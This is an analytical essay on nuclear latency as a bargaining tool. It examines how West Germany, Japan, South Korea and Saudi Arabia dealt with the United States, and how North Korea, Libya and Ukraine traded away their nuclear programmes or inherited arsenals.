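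In 1957 West Germany quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it soon after he returned to power in France in 1958, and West Germany did not try again. According to Lanoszka, it hedged instead by building up its nuclear industry and refusing to commit to a treaty. By 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years its power reactors would produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year, although West Germany would still have had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

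West Germany wanted Washington to give it a share in the control of NATO's nuclear weapons. The United States offered it the Multilateral Force, a proposed nuclear force with crews from several NATO countries. West German ministers argued that the force would strengthen moderate politicians and help prevent "nationalistic adventures". They were hinting that a later government might want its own bomb if the plan failed, which American officials already worried about. President Johnson told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that an unresolved German problem could produce another Hitler.

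The plan failed anyway. Britain and France would not support it, the Soviet Union campaigned against it, and by the end West Germany was its only real supporter. Miller notes that the plan's collapse weakened American assurances and led West Germany to consider nuclear weapons again. In its place NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, which let members without nuclear weapons get information and discuss plans but gave West Germany no control over the weapons.

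West Germany did better in the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its officials feared that international inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and objected to giving up the bomb permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, could apply the IAEA's controls. They also set the treaty's first term at 25 years instead of making it permanent. The United States separately accepted that a future federal European state could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France was part of it.

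West Germany's nuclear potential probably helped it win these changes, because a treaty without West Germany would have been of little use to the Soviet Union or to West Germany's neighbours. But the negotiators also needed many other industrial countries to sign, and Japan too complained about industrial espionage and inferior status. The negotiators might therefore have had to meet some of these objections anyway.

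West Germany still did not sign the treaty after these changes. The Christian Democratic chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, governed in coalition with the Social Democrats. Politicians in his own camp strongly opposed the treaty, and the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, threatened to bring down the government over it. West Germany signed in November 1969, shortly after the Social Democrat Willy Brandt became chancellor in a government that excluded Kiesinger's party.

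### What made West Germany sign?

Gerzhoy attributes the decision to American coercion. For him, the decisive evidence is a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy from Kiesinger. According to the American record, Rostow warned that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and might be destroyed.

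Lanoszka thinks Gerzhoy makes too much of this conversation. West Germany had already decided against its own bomb, and Barzel apparently left the warning out of his report to Kiesinger, so it may not have influenced the chancellor. Kiesinger never signed the treaty; it was Brandt who signed, when Nixon was president and the American government mostly stood aside. According to one American document, the "absence of pressure" reduced German resistance.

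Brandt wanted to improve relations with Eastern Europe, and joining the treaty was one of the Soviet bloc's conditions for believing him. In Lanoszka's account, therefore, West Germany's restraint mainly gained it goodwill in Moscow. Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016) debated the American role further in *Correspondence*.

Gerzhoy's argument is stronger if coercion includes implicit threats. In mid-1968 Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr wrote that refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty would strain relations with "our protector, the United States" and isolate West Germany from its other allies. Kiesinger conceded in 1969 that nobody could do anything against a superpower and that West Germany would have to sign. Lanoszka quotes both men and accepts that the alliance limited what West Germany could do, but he calls the pressure diffuse.

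American threats over money provide another test. The United States kept six divisions in West Germany, which cost it about $675 million a year in foreign exchange, and wanted West Germany to offset this by buying American weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told his West German counterpart that without the purchases, the United States could not accept the drain on its gold. Even so, a year after the 1964 offset agreement took effect, West Germany had paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion due.

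An American threat to withdraw over a bomb might be more believable than one over a debt, since a bomb could drag the United States into a war. But in both disputes West Germany knew that an American withdrawal would weaken the defence of all Western Europe. West Germany depended heavily on the United States, but the United States also needed to defend it, so American threats to abandon it were hard to believe.

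Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, writes that West Germany's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 only "seemingly settled" whether Germany might have its own nuclear weapons.

### Japan's hints

Japan was less exposed to invasion, and in the 1950s its leaders wanted American ground troops to leave. China's first nuclear test in October 1964 made them look more closely at American protection. In January 1965 the new prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told President Johnson that if the Chinese communists had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them too. On the same visit, he told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Japan opposed nuclear weapons. The two governments then issued a statement stressing their commitment to each other's security, and in 1967 Sato asked Johnson to repeat the promise to defend Japan.

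Sato may have been bargaining, since he combined a hint with a request. But he did not openly link the two, and he was speaking three months after a hostile neighbour had tested a bomb. A leader who wanted no concessions might have said the same.

His government was also studying the subject privately. A report for the Cabinet Research Office in December 1964 recommended developing a latent capability by investing in nuclear power, satellites and missile technology. Four university scholars then produced a two-volume study. The first volume, finished in 1968, examined the technical, economic and organisational aspects of building a bomb and made no recommendation. The second, in 1970, advised against building one because Japan was too small and crowded to withstand a nuclear attack and because a bomb would provoke its communist neighbours and Washington.

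Lanoszka links these studies to Japan's fear that the United States was leaving Asia. In March 1968 Johnson announced that he would scale back the war in Vietnam, and Nixon later told allies in Asia to do more for their own defence. In 1969 Japan made centrifuge development a national priority, and after some early success the researchers' budget rose tenfold. Japan also had civilian reasons for this work, since it imported nearly all its oil. The secret studies are good evidence that officials were considering their options, but they do little to show that Japan was bargaining, because a threat has to be communicated to the other side.

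### Okinawa and the delayed treaty

The return of Okinawa, which the United States had held since 1945, is the best candidate for a deliberate trade. Volpe argues that Japanese officials threatened to keep their civilian nuclear programme free of restrictions to get the island back. Nixon agreed in November 1969 to return it, Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty three months later, and the United States handed the island over in 1972. The historian Ayako Kusunoki also conjectures that Sato timed Japan's acceptance of the treaty to help get Okinawa back without American nuclear weapons on it.

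Nixon had other reasons to agree. Continued occupation was turning the Japanese public against the alliance, and he wanted to keep the bases on Okinawa, which the United States was using for the war in Vietnam. The agreement let him keep them. Sato had pledged that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory, but he secretly agreed that the United States could bring them back in an emergency. Sato was also under pressure to limit Japanese textile exports. Because so many issues were involved, nobody can say how much the treaty signature influenced Nixon's decision.

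Japan then waited six years to ratify. It asked for progress on disarmament, security guarantees for countries without nuclear weapons, and equal access to civilian technology. In early 1975 it won an inspection agreement similar to the European one. That April its foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, got the United States to restate that it would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. The Japanese parliament ratified the treaty in June 1976.

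The delay had a lot to do with Japanese politics, so this was less clearly a successful bargain than it looks on paper. Prime Minister Takeo Miki was in a weak position in a party divided by factions and a bribery scandal. Nationalist members objected that the treaty would bind Japan for decades while the United States could end the alliance at a year's notice. Miyazawa needed the American statement to win over politicians at home. Washington had done little more to hurry him than tell Miki's government privately that it hoped Japan would ratify early.

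The United States had strong leverage over Japan. About 90 percent of Japan's imported uranium and enrichment services came from America, and a 1972 agreement gave Washington a legal say over reprocessing. President Carter tried to use this leverage in 1977, when Japan was about to start a reprocessing plant at Tokai. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant "a life or death issue". The two sides settled on a two-year trial, and Japan postponed its plutonium breeder reactor programme. Lanoszka cites two explanations for Carter's compromise, neither of which depends on a Japanese threat to build a bomb: the Soviet military build-up in the region and Carter's unwillingness to risk the alliance.

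### Does Japan bargain with its latency or merely have it?

Volpe's definition is a fair test because it requires a working plant, a demand, and a link between the two. Japan has had a working plant continuously for about half a century. It came closest to meeting all three requirements over Okinawa, and perhaps over the treaty. Its bluntest recorded threat was aimed at an enemy. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka told Nixon he had warned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to give the Japanese "too rough a time" because they were quite capable of making nuclear weapons.

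Later statements also tend to be about deterring rivals. Fuhrmann quotes two former defence ministers who thought Japan's capability had a deterrent effect, and a defence ministry official who expected Japan to start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil.

Japan held about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, of which 8.6 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than a thousand bombs. Japan says the plutonium is for reactor fuel and has promised to reduce the stock, whereas a government using it to bargain would attach a demand to it. The stock may still influence American officials without Japan mentioning it, because they know that a badly frightened Japan could build nuclear weapons.

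Japanese politicians have started to discuss nuclear weapons more openly. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to promise that Sato's three principles would remain unchanged in the national security strategy, which her government planned to revise by the end of 2026. In December an official in her office told reporters, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government replied that it was keeping the principles.

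Most of this debate concerns the third principle, which keeps American nuclear weapons out of Japan. Relaxing it would tie Japan more closely to the United States, so proposing it is an odd way to threaten independence. The debate does suggest that some leaders want stronger American protection, and talk of a Japanese bomb could make Washington more willing to provide it. But the official's remark came with no demand, and the government disowned it within a day or so. For now, Japan only occasionally uses its latency to bargain.

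### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea was poorer than Japan, shared a land border with its enemy, and relied on American soldiers. It had sent about 50,000 troops to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, and its leaders thought this would keep American forces in Korea. In 1970 Nixon told them he was withdrawing a division, which would cut the number of American troops there from 61,000 to about 40,000. President Park Chung-hee called it a "profound shock".

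Park's government set up two defence agencies and in 1972 began a secret weapons programme, Project 890. By 1974 it had contracted a French company to design a reprocessing plant and was arranging to buy a Canadian reactor suited to making weapons plutonium. Lanoszka describes the programme as still largely aspirational at that point.

Volpe argues that South Korea wanted a plutonium capability to prevent the withdrawal of American forces. The first division had left by the time the programme began, so the timing fits better with preventing a further withdrawal. Park could use the French plant as a bargaining chip because other governments knew about the contract, but the weapons programme was secret and could only be used that way after someone discovered it. The weapons programme therefore looks more like insurance for a country that expected to face North Korea alone.

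American officials discovered the programme after India's 1974 nuclear test made them more alert. Washington pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in 1975, and to cancel the French plant. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that going ahead with the plant would endanger the political and security partnership, as well as American technology and finance for South Korea's power reactors. South Korea gave up the plant early in 1976. When American officials suspected it was still interested in the programme, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said Washington would review the whole relationship if South Korea continued.

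South Korea is the clearest case for Gerzhoy's theory. It depended on American forces, the United States put the alliance at risk, and South Korea gave way. However, the Americans threatened the reactors and the alliance together, so we can't tell from this case which threat mattered more. Lanoszka thinks South Korea gave way mainly because of the reactors and loans. He also notes that it was an easy target because it had contracts but no working plant.

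The success was incomplete, because South Korean interest in a bomb returned in 1977 when President Carter announced that he would withdraw all American ground troops. A South Korean scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could calm matters by giving South Korea the same nuclear guarantee it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had the guarantee and American nuclear weapons on its soil. The episode supports Lanoszka's view that allies put more weight on troops than on nuclear promises.

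Carter later dropped the withdrawal. Volpe could count this as a concession, but American intelligence had also raised its estimate of the North Korean army, and many members of Congress opposed the plan. In the early 1980s, South Korean scientists did plutonium work that broke the inspection rules.

### South Korea since 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which created a Nuclear Consultative Group where the two countries discuss how the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea. The United States also promised more visible deployments, including a visit by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

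The exchange resembles the one in the 1960s with West Germany, which also wanted some control and received consultation. The South Korean case fits poorly with Volpe's claim that a state needs a working plant to bargain well. South Korea had no such plant, so its leverage must have come from something else, perhaps its large reactor industry and the opinion polls showing that most South Koreans wanted a bomb. North Korea's growing arsenal could also explain the declaration, since it gave Washington reason to strengthen its guarantee whatever Yoon said.

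South Korea next asked for technology. It has long wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, but its nuclear agreement with the United States requires American consent. In a joint statement in November 2025, Washington approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered attack submarines. It also supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing, on terms to be settled in later talks. Submarine reactors also raise a difficulty, because IAEA rules let a country withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while using it to power a ship.

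South Korea got these concessions in a package in which it promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, part of it in American shipyards. That investment is the simpler explanation for the concessions, which South Korea did not get by threatening to build a bomb. Its new president, Lee Jae-myung, presented the submarines as conventionally armed.

If the enrichment talks succeed, the concession will also bring South Korea closer to a bomb. Unlike troops or consultation, an enrichment plant shortens an ally's breakout time and strengthens its position the next time it asks its protector for something.

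### Saudi Arabia's promise to match Iran

Saudi Arabia has bargained with even less nuclear capability. It had no enrichment or reprocessing plant when it promised in 2015 to match whatever enrichment capability Iran was allowed to keep. Volpe interprets this as an attempt to gain leverage in talks about a formal defence treaty and conventional weapons. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman went further and said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible.

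Under Volpe's theory these threats should be weak, because Saudi Arabia would probably have needed many years to open even a first centrifuge plant, and the United States would have had plenty of time to interfere. The Saudi government could shorten the wait only by buying what it couldn't build, perhaps from Pakistan, with which it signed a mutual defence agreement in September 2025. Unlike the other three countries, Saudi Arabia also has no American defence treaty to lose, so the United States, as the protector in Gerzhoy's theory, has less to threaten it with.

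Yet Saudi Arabia has gained much. In November 2025 it signed a defence agreement with the United States, though not a Senate-approved treaty. President Trump agreed to sell it F-35 fighters, and the two governments announced that they had finished negotiations on civilian nuclear cooperation.

The dispute over the nuclear agreement is about enrichment. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for American nuclear technology, a commitment that supporters of strict controls call the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia has for years refused to make the same commitment. Jane Darby Menton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, asks whether the Saudi agreement is moving away from that standard, and wants Congress to question whether the agreement's more unusual features serve American interests.

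The crown prince's warning about an Iranian bomb may have made American officials more eager to bring Saudi Arabia into an agreement they could influence. But he could have asked for better terms without any nuclear threat, because he had also promised very large investments in the United States and could have bought reactors from China or Russia.

### Who put pressure on whom?

| Ally | Nuclear capability | What it wanted | What it threatened or hinted | What it got | Other possible reasons |
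|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | Growing civilian industry | Shared control of NATO weapons, a weaker treaty | A later government might want a bomb | Consultation and changes to the treaty | The treaty needed many signatures |
| Japan, 1965–76 | First enrichment and reprocessing work | Guarantees, Okinawa, equal inspections | Matching China, staying outside the treaty | All three | American need for bases, Japanese public opinion |
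| South Korea, 1970s | Contract for a plant | American troops to stay | Building a bomb if they left | No lasting gain for giving up the plant; a later withdrawal stopped | North Korea's army, opposition in Congress |
| South Korea, 2023–25 | Laboratory work, large reactor industry | A say in nuclear planning, then technology | Its own bomb if the danger grew | Consultation, support for submarines and enrichment | North Korea's arsenal, investment |
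| Saudi Arabia, 2015–25 | No plant | Defence treaty, weapons, technology | Matching Iran | Defence and nuclear agreements | Investment, rival suppliers |

Volpe and Gerzhoy could both be right about the same negotiation. If an ally hints that it might build a bomb, and its protector responds by both threatening to leave and offering reassurance, Volpe would notice the reassurance and Gerzhoy the threat. Comparing what the ally had before it raised the nuclear question with what it had at the end helps to choose between their accounts. South Korea had little more in 1976 than in 1970, mainly because of American pressure. West Germany and Japan ended up with better terms, and there is little evidence that a specific American threat swayed either of them.

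The difference between the cases seems to depend on what the United States could withhold without hurting itself. By the 1970s the Japanese and American economies were so closely linked that sanctions would have hurt both, while South Korea still needed American loans and reactors. This fits Lanoszka's emphasis on economic dependence better than Gerzhoy's on military dependence, because West Germany relied heavily on American forces and still held out for years. But four countries are too few to settle the matter, and South Korea was behind the others in nuclear technology as well as in wealth.

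Gerzhoy also has to explain why allies start programmes that their protector will force them to abandon. Miller suggests that they may hope to keep the work secret or may want a bargaining chip. They may also not have expected the pressure, because, according to Miller, the United States had no strong reputation for punishing such programmes until the 1970s. If he is right, later allies may have decided not to begin at all, and the most effective American threats would have left almost no record. Lanoszka doubts that the lesson spread so widely, because Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly and both later returned to suspicious work.

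Fuhrmann found a statistical link between latency and American troops among restrained allies, but it can't show which of these accounts is right, because the extra troops could be either a concession that the ally extracted or an assurance that accompanied an American threat. In West Germany, American officials discussed troop numbers mainly in terms of money and the Soviet army, and in South Korea a planned troop withdrawal came before the weapons programme.

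## Trading a programme away: North Korea, Libya and Ukraine

South Korea still had American troops and an American guarantee after it gave up its reprocessing plant. When a state outside such an alliance trades away its nuclear option, it has only what the other side hands over and whatever promises the other side keeps. North Korea, Libya and Ukraine each made this kind of trade.

### What North Korea had to sell

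North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure, but delayed inspections until 1992. According to Pollack (2003), *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, IAEA inspectors then found serious discrepancies in North Korea's declarations and asked in February 1993 to see two more sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. A month later North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal once the United States began negotiating with it in June.

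In 1994 North Korean technicians began unloading the small reactor at Yongbyon without inspectors present. The used fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration planned an air strike on the complex, although senior officials assumed it would start a full-scale war. In June former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the nuclear programme in exchange for talks.

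The CIA thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The bigger worry was two larger reactors under construction, which according to Pollack would have produced about 275 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than forty bombs. The United States was therefore paying mainly to prevent bombs that North Korea could not yet make.

### The Agreed Framework, term by term

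The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. The table compares the agreement's main terms with what the two sides had done by the end of 2002.

| Term | When due | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactor and reprocessing plant and stops building the larger reactors | At once | Frozen for eight years, until December 2002 |
| North Korea seals 8,000 used fuel rods in canisters, then lets them leave the country | Removal once nuclear parts for the first new reactor began to arrive | Sealed by June 2000, never removed |
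| North Korea accounts for its past plutonium and opens undeclared sites | Once a "significant portion" of the new reactor project was complete | Not done |
| North Korea dismantles the unfinished reactors | Before the second new reactor was complete | Not done |
| The United States arranges two light-water reactors | Target date of 2003 | First concrete poured in August 2002 |
| The United States supplies 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | Until the first new reactor was complete | Supplied until the end of 2002 |
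| Both sides normalise relations | No fixed date | Some American sanctions eased, no exchange of ambassadors |

Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, explains that their plutonium is harder to divert to weapons. North Korea could not make the fuel for these reactors, so it would have depended on foreign suppliers. The estimated cost was over $4.6 billion. This was more than Washington wanted to pay alone, so it set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), and South Korea and Japan provided most of the money.

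According to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014), the United States spent $403.7 million through KEDO between 1995 and 2003. The money covered only the oil and KEDO's running costs. That is about $50 million for each year of the freeze, which looks cheap for preventing the production of forty bombs a year.

North Korea received much less than the reactors' price suggests. *KEDO* (2021), a 38 North essay by a former participant in the project, points out that nearly all the money spent on the reactors went to factories in South Korea and Japan. North Korea's grid could not have used the power without an expensive upgrade, and smaller power stations would have suited it better. Sigal and von Hippel (2023), reviewing the book *Hinge Points*, report that North Korean officials said the reactors stood for a long-term American commitment, since the United States and its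 allies would have had to keep supplying fuel and services. This may be why North Korea wanted them so much.

### Why the frozen programme kept its value

The freeze left the working reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel rods and the trained staff in North Korea. In May 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) estimated that restarting Yongbyon could let North Korea openly produce weapons within six months. North Korea said it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods between mid-January and the end of June that year. So from 1995 to late 2002 it could accept fuel oil in exchange for not making plutonium, while staying perhaps half a year away from a new supply of it.

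This gave North Korea a threat to use whenever deliveries fell behind. In February 2001 its foreign ministry warned that the country need not be bound by the agreement if the United States did not honestly carry it out. The ministry also demanded compensation for the electricity it said the country was losing.

North Korea sought payment for other concessions in the same way. It asked for a billion dollars a year to stop exporting missiles, and the United States refused. When American officials suspected in 1998 that an underground site at Kumchang-ri was nuclear, North Korea wanted payment for letting them inspect it. The United States refused to pay directly but increased its food aid from $73 million in the 1998 fiscal year to $222 million in 1999. North Korea was suffering a famine, so some of that increase might have come anyway. Inspectors visited the site in May 1999 and found no nuclear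 activity.

North Korea did permanently lose two large, unfinished reactors to the freeze. *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004), testimony to the US Senate, describes the larger Yongbyon reactor as Hecker saw it in January 2004. North Korean staff said it had been within a year of completion in 1994, but Hecker found cracked concrete and badly corroded steel, and could not tell how much was salvageable. North Korea never resumed work on either of the large reactors. Letting them decay would have been foolish if it had only been pretending to trade, so it was probably serious about at least part of the bargain.

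### Why the deal still failed

North Korea froze its plants first, but its other large concessions depended on progress with the new reactors. That progress was slow, and by June 2002 the reactors were generally not expected until well beyond 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Each delay gave both sides a grievance, North Korea because the reactors were late and Washington because North Korea could wait longer to account for its old plutonium.

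American politics made things worse. Clinton had promised Kim Jong Il to use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built, but he needed Congress to pay for any American replacement for them. The Republicans, many of whom disliked the agreement, won control of Congress less than a month after his government signed it. From 1998 Congress made the president certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before it released money for KEDO.

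The agreement broke down after October 2002, when an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials that the United States knew about a secret uranium enrichment programme. American officials said the North Koreans first denied the programme and then admitted it, but North Korea later denied having admitted anything. KEDO stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

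Some critics think North Korea never intended to carry out the whole deal. The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Dilemma* argues that North Korea would never have let inspectors learn what had happened to its old plutonium, and abandoned the deal once it realised that the Bush administration would enforce inspections. Others doubt the American accusation. *Did North Korea Cheat?* asks whether the Bush administration blurred the difference between enriching uranium for weapons and enriching it to lower levels, which the 1994 agreement also forbade but the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. By 2007, American officials were admitting some doubt about the intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An undone deal*.

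North Korea probably did cheat. In January 2004 its vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, told Hecker's delegation that it had no enrichment equipment and no scientists working on enrichment. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. But the plant does not show how far the work had got by 2002, when the CIA thought a centrifuge facility was at least three years from operating. It also does not show whether North Korea had planned to cheat all along or bought centrifuges in secret because it had stopped believing the reactors would arrive.

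Pollack concludes that neither government saw a compelling reason to keep the agreement. The American decision is still hard to defend on technical grounds, because Washington abandoned a working plutonium freeze in response to an enrichment plant that was not yet operating. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had no weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, and enough for about 45 in 2020. If the freeze had survived, North Korea might still have built an arsenal from uranium, but more slowly at first, because the freeze kept it from using the estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium in the 8,000 rods, which it could extract within months.

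### Showing the plutonium

North Korea wanted the United States to know that it had extracted the plutonium. In January 2004 it invited an unofficial American delegation to Yongbyon, including Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to Fuhrmann, the hosts showed Hecker a jar of plutonium and told the visitors, "now you have seen our deterrent".

Hecker's testimony, given less than two weeks after he visited the plant, describes a more hesitant exchange. A North Korean ambassador, Li Gun, asked Hecker whether the visit had convinced him that the country had a deterrent. Hecker replied that he had seen nothing that would let him judge. North Korea could apparently make plutonium metal, but he had no evidence that it could build a bomb or fit one to a missile. He also could not confirm what was in the jar. It was heavy, felt slightly warm in a cold building,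 and set off a radiation counter, all of which was consistent with plutonium.

Kim Gye Gwan was also trying to persuade the Americans to accept another freeze. He told them that they would see at Yongbyon how important a freeze would be, and warned that delay would let the arsenal grow. Yet he worried that the United States might use their findings as a pretext to attack. He needed them to believe that North Korea had the plutonium and that it was not too late for a deal, which is an example of Volpe's threat-assurance trade-off.

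No deal followed in time to prevent a nuclear test. KEDO ended the reactor project in May 2006, when it was 34.5 percent complete according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. North Korea carried out its first test that October. The explosion was much weaker than expected, but North Korea was no longer a latent state.

North Korea then traded a shutdown of the same reactor for aid a second time. In February 2007 five governments offered it energy aid worth up to a million tons of fuel oil if it closed and disabled Yongbyon. It had received about 745,000 tons' worth when the talks broke down in 2009, partly over how to verify what it had done. That was about a year and a half of oil at the 1994 rate, and this time nobody was building reactors for it. The smaller payment fits Volpe's view that a state loses bargaining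 power when it gets too close to a bomb. It also fits the simpler explanation that governments that had already paid for one freeze were less willing to pay for another.

### What Libya gave up in 2003

Libya had much less to bargain with. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it had worked secretly on enrichment since the early 1980s and began buying centrifuges in 1997 from the black-market network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. It ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type. The Acronym Institute reports that by December 2003 Libya had received many parts for them, but these were mainly casings.

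The Arms Control Association noted that Libya also had some complete centrifuges but no operating enrichment plant. Libya's representative at the IAEA said the work was at an early stage and had produced no enriched uranium. A Western official quoted by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, called it "a serious programme". Both descriptions seem fair, since Libya had mastered very little of the technology it had bought on a large scale.

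Volpe counts Libya as a successful bargain even though it had no working plant. But he also treats the bargain as tactical. In his account, Libya would have preferred to keep building in secret, and it used talks to gain leverage from a programme under pressure. That explanation fits Libya better than the idea that it built centrifuges in order to trade them.

In return, Libya mostly got back what it had lost. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004, then restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. In April 2004, *Disarming Libya* (Squassoni and Feickert, 2004) called disarmament a necessary but probably not sufficient condition for lifting the sanctions. Libya also escaped punishment for breaking inspection rules. The IAEA (2004) reported the violations to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only"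 and commended Libya for cooperating. Libya did not get power reactors or an American promise to protect its government.

### Sanctions, fear or diplomacy?

Muammar Gaddafi had wanted better relations with the West well before the Iraq war. In 1999 he handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and in secret talks Libyan officials offered to discuss their chemical weapons. The Clinton administration wanted to settle Lockerbie first. The United Nations lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to compensate the families, but the American sanctions still kept out oil companies and equipment that Libya needed.

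Those who credit the Iraq war with Libya's decision to disarm point to the timing. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion, and Libya announced that it would disarm six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, reportedly said Gaddafi had told him that he was afraid after seeing what happened in Iraq.

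Libya was still buying centrifuges while it negotiated. President Bush later described how German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying components to Libya in October 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. Apparently Gaddafi either had not finally decided to give up the programme or wanted a fallback if the talks failed. The seizure made it much harder for him to deny the programme or finish it in secret.

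The talks also mattered, because Gaddafi would not have disarmed without some reason to think that he could do so and stay in power. The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argued in 2005 that pressure worked on Libya partly because the United States was asking for a change of policy rather than a change of government. Sanctions best explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal, and the Iraq war and the intercepted ship help to explain why he made it in 2003.

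By 2009 Libya was complaining that it had received too little. It had almost nothing left to withhold, but that November it tried to bargain with what remained by refusing to let a Russian aircraft collect its last highly enriched uranium, 5.2 kilograms in used reactor fuel. Leaked American diplomatic cables show Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam telling the American ambassador that Libya was fed up with the slow improvement in relations. The fuel left a month later.

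### Did Libya teach others not to disarm?

In March 2011 the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces, with the UN Security Council's authorisation to protect civilians during an uprising. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first air strikes that the West had used the disarmament deal to make Libya easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi that March for packing up his nuclear equipment and giving it to the West.

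North Korea repeated the point after its fourth nuclear test in 2016, and again in 2018, when John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for its disarmament. Some American officials agreed that others had learned this lesson. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, summed it up in 2017 as "If you had nukes, never give them up".

These statements show that governments use Libya as an argument, but they are weaker evidence that Libya changed anyone's policy. North Korea had tested two bombs before 2011, and a government that wants to keep its weapons will pick the example that makes keeping them look sensible. Iran signed a nuclear agreement in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, although it insisted on keeping centrifuges. Both countries fit a more modest version of the lesson, which is that a government may still agree to limits after Libya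 but will be less willing to ship everything out at the start.

It is also doubtful that the programme Gaddafi gave up would have saved him. Libya made its first purchases from Khan in 1997, and at the average pace Fuhrmann found for successful centrifuge programmes, it would have had a large plant in about 2012. Imported machines might have made Libya faster than average, but its earlier failures suggest it would have been slower. A half-finished programme might have made Western governments more cautious in 2011, or given them another reason to attack.

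The intervention harmed the credibility of later American offers, even though no one had formally promised to defend Gaddafi and its supporters can say that he caused it by attacking his own people. It gave other rulers who fear an uprising a reason to think that disarming would make foreign intervention easier.

### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

Ukraine had far more to give up than Libya. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and at least 2,500 shorter-range ones were on Ukrainian soil. But Ukraine was not a latent state in the usual sense, because it had not built the weapons as an independent state and Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the long-range missiles.

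The Ukrainian parliament declared in 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. Ukraine let the shorter-range weapons go to Russia by May 1992 and promised that month to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then slowed down because its leaders had begun to worry about Russia's intentions and noticed that Russia would profit from the uranium in the warheads. In 1993 parliament claimed ownership of the remaining weapons and set conditions for giving them up, including compensation and security guarantees.

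Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed on terms in January 1994. Russia would take the warheads and send Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power stations in return. The United States promised at least $175 million to help with dismantling, and Russia forgave some of Ukraine's energy debts. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994, and the last warheads left in 1996.

In the Budapest Memorandum, which they signed with Ukraine on 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but none of them promised to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they used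 "guarantees" for commitments to allies such as NATO members.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused that March to take part in the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum provides for. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain did not break the memorandum's wording, and they later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, which the memorandum did not require.

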